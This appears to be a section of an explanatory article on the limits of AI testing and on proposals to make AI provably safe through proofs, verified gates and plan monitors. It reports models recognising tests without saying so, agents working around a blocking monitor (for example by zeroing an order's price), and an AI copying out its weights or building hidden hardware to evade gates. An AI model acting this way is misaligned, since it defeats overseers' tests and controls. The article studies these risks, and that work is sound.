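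A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. Engineers had written that rule, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Testers therefore can't assume that the model would behave the same in real use, though the finding doesn't prove that it would behave worse.

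The 3/n bound can be much too low if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model takes no harmful action in 10,000 tests, which would normally give a bound of 3 in 10,000. If it recognised 9,000 of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other 1,000 are evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would give a bound.

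Testers don't know how many tests the model recognised as tests. They can count the cases where its output mentions being tested, but the Opus audit shows that this count can be too low. The model also probably recognises some kinds of test more often than others. A staged emergency in which it could blackmail an executive probably looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so the tests for the most serious behaviour may be the least informative.

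Developers can avoid much of this problem by sampling from real use, where there is no test to recognise. But serious situations are rare in ordinary conversations, so developers would need an enormous sample to find any failures, and those failures would already have affected real people.

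## Proposals to guarantee the safety of AI by proof, and what experts make of them

Testing can't establish how an AI system will behave once conditions change, or once it can tell a test from real use. Since 2023 several research groups have proposed relying on proofs instead. They mainly want to prove properties of what surrounds a large network, such as the chips it runs on, the code it writes and the machines it controls. Few of them expect to prove much about the network's weights.

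### Computers that ask for a proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research put forward an especially ambitious plan in *Provably safe systems*. It starts from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis:

1. The owner of a computer writes down a rule in logic, for instance that a program may read only its own files.
2. Whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys the rule.
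3. The computer checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The owner doesn't have to trust the supplier, who could be a criminal or a hostile AI. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that a checker for the Metamath proof language takes only 300 lines of Python. The small Linux programs that Keel checks already work roughly this way.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the same check into hardware. They imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The group would need a proof of safety at every stage. Without one, the design software would not produce the virus, the graphics processors would not run the uncertified AI program, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would not operate. Governments would set the standards, much as they do for new medicines, but the hardware would enforce them automatically.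 Further rules would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a specified voting procedure.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful AI systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached. That would avoid having to prove things about weights, but only if the rewriting can be done. It's trivial for a task like finding the largest of four numbers, because programmers already know how to write that program. Nobody has turned a large language model into an ordinary program that can do the same job, and the leading systems in 2026 are still neural networks.

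People would still write the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The proof about the HACMS quadcopter's messages concerned a property of this kind. Their virus example is much harder to specify, because proving that a molecule is safe for humans requires a formula for "safe for humans", which is as hard to write as the formula for a harmful reply.

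They also argue that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. This is true only if the proof's premises are true. The Wi-Fi attack and Spectre both did things that a proof had seemed to rule out, without contradicting any theorem. A very capable AI would presumably be better than people at finding such gaps between a proof and the real system.

Some of the technology already exists. Many phones won't start an operating system without the manufacturer's digital signature, so hardware can enforce a condition on software. But a signature only shows who approved the software, and a proof would have to show what it does. As far as is publicly known, nobody sells an AI processor that requires one.

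### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a more general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

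A speed governor for a car shows how these fit together. Suppose a neural network drives the car, and a short program takes over the brakes whenever the car gets too close to an obstacle:

```
World model:    the obstacle stands still, the brakes act at once,
                and braking reduces the speed v by at least
                a metres per second every second
Specification:  the gap to the obstacle never falls below 0
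Governor:       brake whenever gap ≤ v²/(2a)
```

The car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a = 5, that distance is 400/10 = 40 metres.

To prove that the governor works, let the margin be the gap minus v²/(2a). If the brakes actually slow the car by b metres per second every second, a little calculus shows how the margin changes while the car is braking:

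```
rate of change of the margin = v × (b/a − 1)
```

In the world model, b is at least a, so the margin never shrinks. If the margin is at least 0 when braking starts, it stays at least 0, and so does the gap. The proof uses no facts about the neural network, so it would hold even if the network chose speeds at random. The filter's guarantee of valid JSON likewise holds whatever the language model's weights are.

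Suppose the road is icy, so that b is 1. The margin starts to shrink as soon as the governor brakes. The car needs 200 metres to stop and has 40, so it hits the obstacle at about 18 metres per second. Every step of the proof is correct, but the car crashes because the world model was wrong about the road.

A designer can protect against ice by assuming weaker brakes, but this makes the car slower:

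| Braking assumed | Gap at which the governor brakes, at 20 m/s | Result on ice | Highest speed with 50 m of clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | Crash at 17.9 m/s | 22.4 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 67 m | Crash at 16.3 m/s | 17.3 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | Stops in time | 10 m/s |

Under the last assumption, the car could not drive faster than 36 km/h on a dry street with 50 metres of visibility, so few people would buy it.

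Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees that are probabilities. The world model might include a 1 in 10,000 chance that the brakes fall short of 5 m/s² in an emergency stop. The theorem would then be that at most one emergency stop in 10,000 ends in a crash. This is more realistic, but the figure for the brakes still has to come from measurements. By the 3/n rule, supporting it with 95 per cent confidence would take 30,000 emergency stops in representative conditions, with no shortfall in any of them.

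The governor has another weak point. It needs a measurement of the gap, and in a real car a neural network probably estimates this from camera images. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the governor receives data showing a clear road and doesn't brake. The proof covers the decision to brake but not the car's perception, which has to be tested like any other learned system.

The hope of proving only a small controlling part correct predates these proposals. In 2013, MIRI suggested that perhaps only the top layer of an AI's control system would be simple enough for proofs of correctness. The governor is simple enough, but what it controls is also simple, since the governor needs only one measurement and has one safe action, braking, which has no equivalent for an AI that runs a company.

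### ARIA's programme and related projects

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, has been trying to build a version of this since mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who directs the programme, gives an insider's account of how it has changed.

ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI proposes to do. It now thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and has turned to making society more resilient instead. It also cancelled plans to train AI models specially for this work, because general models had improved faster than it expected, and moved the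 £18 million set aside for that training to tools.

The tools are mainly for AI agents. One is a common mathematical language for describing systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Another is a database that can reject any new entry that lacks a valid proof, so that many agents can work on the same large model without corrupting it. ARIA is also funding ways to help people review specifications, because people still have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them when AI does the rest of the work.

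Ammann puts particular hope in certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The margin in the braking example is one. Anyone who has its formula can confirm in a few lines that it never shrinks, without knowing anything else about the governor. Nobody could write such a formula by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, so researchers train a second network to act as the certificate. A verifier still has to show that this network has the required property in every state. The tools in VNN-COMP solve this kind of problem well when a state consists of a few numbers, as in ACAS Xu, but badly when it consists of thousands.

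ARIA also addresses the icy road. In one design that Ammann describes, a main controller works alongside a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers all three together. Another monitor compares the system's observations with its world model's predictions. On the icy road, it could detect that the brakes were slowing the car at 1 m/s² instead of the predicted 5. But if it first detected this at a gap of 40 metres, the car could not stop in time. The monitor would have to detect the ice earlier, perhaps from a light touch of the brakes on the way, and the designers would have to think of that in advance.

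The programme ends in late 2027. The 2026 thesis describes what ARIA wants to build and gives no results from a working gatekeeper. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where AI has made both attack and verification much easier. One project ARIA funds is Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. Donaldson (2026), one of its leaders, says the project will use AI and proof assistants to build verified software for running language models. Success would make the computer that runs a model harder to break into, but would not show anything about the model's answers.

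American projects have made a similar choice. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, with the company Math, Inc., to verify the old C code behind critical infrastructure. The project's sponsors hope to cut the work from person-years to person-days. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, proposes data centres designed to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing AI models. They would combine formal methods with strict partitions and data diodes, hardware that lets data through in only one direction. RAND thinks they could be built today with established technology.

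These projects follow the spirit of Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion to begin with security, but none tries to prove that an AI system is safe in general.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticized these proposals in detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He compared Guaranteed Safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to calculate forces and tolerances in a bridge. Those models are useful, but the AI proposals require much more, namely formal guarantees about what an AI system does in the world. Omohundro replied in the discussion that followed, which other readers also joined.

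Dickson's most basic objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. A proof has to start from premises, and nobody can write down the premises for most of the threats that worry people. Omohundro disagreed about physics, arguing that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models, some of which researchers are now translating into Lean.

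Knowing the basic laws doesn't help much if nobody can calculate with them. One reader who agreed with Omohundro about the laws still thought that the best simulations from the theory of quarks could handle only about two protons or neutrons, while the nucleus of an oxygen atom has 16. Engineers use approximations instead. Another reader objected that these approximations differ for each problem and that people choose them with the help of experiments. Someone who knew only the basic theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out in detail how it freezes under pressure. Similarly, in the braking example, people measure the grip of a tyre on ice rather than derive it from particle physics.

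Advocates can reply that a proof needs only a conservative bound, not an exact prediction. For example, the governor's proof holds for any brakes at least as good as the model assumes. This reply works where the worst case is still tolerable, as it is for bridges and, if they drive more slowly, for cars. It fails for a new molecule, because the only bound anyone could justify in advance might be that the molecule could kill people, and a machine that assumed this would never make anything new. A synthesis machine could instead compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. That rule is precise enough for a programmer to prove that the machine follows it, but the proof wouldn't show that an unlisted sequence was harmless.

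The proofs of 2026 have not changed this part of the argument. They start from descriptions of processors, which, unlike the human immune system, were designed to match a specification. Even so, the xv6 project found a mistake in the standard RISC-V model.

The next objection is that, even with complete laws, a verifier can't predict what a system will do without knowing the state it starts in, which people often can't measure accurately enough. Conservative bounds work better here. Suppose the car's sensors can be wrong by 2 metres about the gap and by 0.5 m/s about the speed, and that the brakes slow the car by at least 4 m/s². At a measured speed of 20 m/s, the governor should assume 20.5, which gives a stopping distance of 52.5 metres, and brake at a measured gap of 54.5. The proof then covers every error within those limits. Again, this relies on having only a few numbers to measure,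 each with a known range of error. A proof about how a drug affects one patient would need a great many facts about the patient's body, most of which no doctor can measure.

Dickson also objected that a proof about a design isn't a proof about the machine somebody has bought. The brakes may be worn, or someone may have replaced a chip. People can check a proof on any computer, but they have to keep inspecting a machine to know whether the proof applies to it. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to have secure hardware check the proofs itself and refuse to run other code. This moves the difficulty to the secure hardware, which somebody still has to build correctly and protect from tampering. Ammann's thesis lists the same difficulty among ARIA's open problems. A regulator who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

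The 2026 results help somewhat with this. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, and the one about Signal, are about the compiled program, so users can compare the file on their computer with the file in the theorem. But the proofs still assume that the hardware works correctly.

Dickson's last main objection was that by the time AI could build the models and proofs such a system needs, if it ever could, dangerous AI would already exist. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast has turned out well for proofs of software. In 2024 a sceptic could reasonably point to the 20 person-years spent on seL4, but by the end of 2026 AI agents had proved properties of more than a hundred libraries, a small operating system and the core of Signal.

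ARIA's experience supports Dickson on a different aspect of timing. AI improved quickly, which sped up the proofs but also helped to derail the original programme, and international agreement didn't keep pace. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends even more on such agreement, because it requires every maker of powerful chips to adopt the same standard, which AI can't bring about by finding proofs.

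Omohundro had also answered a more familiar criticism, that the halting problem makes it impossible to verify arbitrary software. Nobody needs to do that, Omohundro said, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. The history of seL4 supports this, since its developers gave up convenient features of C to make the proof easier. Most of the 123 libraries in the newer proofs, however, were written years ago by programmers who weren't thinking about verification, and AI agents still proved that they don't crash under their tests. Designing for provability therefore seems less necessary for ordinary code than Omohundro supposed. It remains the main hope for learned systems, though certified training shows that it can make them less accurate.

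### Harm done somewhere else

In the same discussion, a supporter of proof-carrying code raised a problem that neither better physics nor faster provers would solve. A proof can show that a program is safe from attack, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. It is much harder to show that the program will not damage something else. Suppose a program sends a series of innocent-looking requests to a database on the internet, and these set off a bug that nobody has discovered. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach, including its unknown bugs. A program that affects nothing outside itself would satisfy any rule against such damage, but would be useless.

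The best reply is to verify the few channels, or gates, through which an AI system can act, rather than try to prove that the system will do no harm anywhere. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of such gates in a data centre. One is verified network equipment that limits how much data an AI agent can send out. If a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, an agent needs nearly three years to copy them out, however capable it is. Other gates would control which agents can communicate with each other, or guarantee that the log of an agent's actions is complete.

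The recent proofs strengthen this reply more than any other. Gates are ordinary software with specifications that fit on a page, and AI agents have become good at verifying software of this kind. The HACMS helicopter already used such a gate between the camera's software and the flight computer. But a gate limits only what its designers chose to measure. A cap on gigabytes, for example, doesn't stop an agent from sending a short message that persuades someone to do something dangerous. Gekker and colleagues also point out that an outsider can copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers, and those answers must pass through the gate for anyone to use the model.

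Another reader pointed out that an AI could avoid the gates by building its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. He hoped that every AI would eventually run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the time before then would be the most dangerous. He also said he was mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure from AI, not with proving that something like a human brain would always act safely. The title of his paper with Tegmark suggests a broader aim, since it calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI".

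Other advocates have narrowed their aims too. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* favours using formal methods to harden infrastructure, but calls applying them to the learned component itself "a nonstarter", citing how much work compact proofs take even for toy transformers. In this view, verified modules are one of several layers of protection, all of them imperfect.

### How experts rank the work

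Opinions are weaker evidence than theorems or bug counts, but they help in deciding what to fund, since no theorem can show whether a line of research will succeed. Most of the people quoted so far have a stake in the answer. Omohundro and Tegmark are promoting their own plan, and Ammann and Donaldson spend ARIA's money. Donaldson's view deserves some extra weight because he had moved most, though not all, of his work from formal methods to fuzzing. He thinks the AI models of late 2025 changed the prospects for formal methods. He used them to prove a sizeable theorem in Lean, which he had never used before.

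*AI Security Priorities* reports a more systematic assessment, in which 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for their importance to AI security. The organisers were from RAND and the security company Irregular. Seven more experts then estimated how much effort each project would take. "Provable prevention" of specific actions by an AI, such as copying itself out of a data centre, ranked ninth in importance after the organisers merged some similar entries, but it was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

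The organisers calculated cost-effectiveness like this:

```
                         average importance
cost-effectiveness = -----------------------------------------
                     average effort × (existing projects + 1)
```

Provable prevention scored 35.2 for importance and 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective project, a public collection of security guides, scored 8.75 and 2.29. Guides are easy to write, which explains part of the difference. But the formula also lowers a project's cost-effectiveness score for each group already working on it, even if that group is making no progress. A low score can therefore mean that the work is hard, that many groups already do it, or both.

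The ninth-place ranking also depends heavily on individual ratings. The experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the organisers converted a 4 into 10 points and a 5 into 100. If all 14 experts rated provable prevention, changing one 4 to a 5 would have raised its average by about 6.4 points and moved it up to fifth place. Changing one 5 to a 4 would have dropped it out of the top ten. It's fair to conclude that these experts thought the work important, but not much more.

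The experts' effort estimates may already be out of date. The report describes the situation in early 2026, so the estimates probably predate the large proofs that AI agents produced that autumn. Gekker and colleagues expected AI to make such work practical on a larger scale. If they were right, verified gates should have become more cost-effective since.

Several of the report's authors disclose that they would gain if people followed its advice. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and the disclosure lists formal verification among the recommendations that could expand the company's market. RAND had the report reviewed by people with no financial interest in the companies. But RAND isn't neutral on this subject either, since one of its centres conceived and paid for the HighVoltage project.

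### Checking the plans of AI agents

A gatekeeper would have to check what an AI agent intends to do, and researchers have already built many small systems for this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. A plan is a list of actions, such as looking up a customer, changing an order and sending a refund. A typical safety property requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before it opens the account.

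A program can easily check such a property once somebody has written it in logic, but writing it causes most of the trouble. On one test, language models translated planning tasks from English into a formal language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. Even a perfect verifier would have checked the wrong specification in the other cases. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, which agrees with what Tolmach and Klaus found for software.

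The methods closest to practical use watch the agent while it works and block actions that break a rule. In a study of household agents, such a monitor reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. But its guarantees covered only single actions or short sequences, and a plan can be unsafe even when each action in it looks acceptable.

Another study found that agents can fail to do their job safely even when a monitor blocks most of their unsafe actions. It tested agents that handle customer transactions, with a monitor that blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents looked for another. An agent that is barred from issuing a refund without an identity check might, for example, change the price of the order to zero. The speed governor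 doesn't have this problem, because a stopped car can't reach the obstacle another way.

Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and consider it the most consequential finding in their review. It comes from a single study, though, and a better agent might ask for permission when an action is blocked. They graded nine of the field's main claims on a scale that medical researchers use for the strength of evidence. Seven got the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that further studies would probably produce quite different numbers. The review also has weaknesses, since one person originally screened the studies, though three members of the team later repeated a search to check the screening.

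None of the 38 studies describes a method that is sound, complete and scalable, captures what people mean, and leaves the agent useful. A gatekeeper for general-purpose AI would need nearly all of these properties. A gate that only counts gigabytes can do without most of them, which is probably why the funded projects in 2026 have mostly chosen to build gates of that kind.
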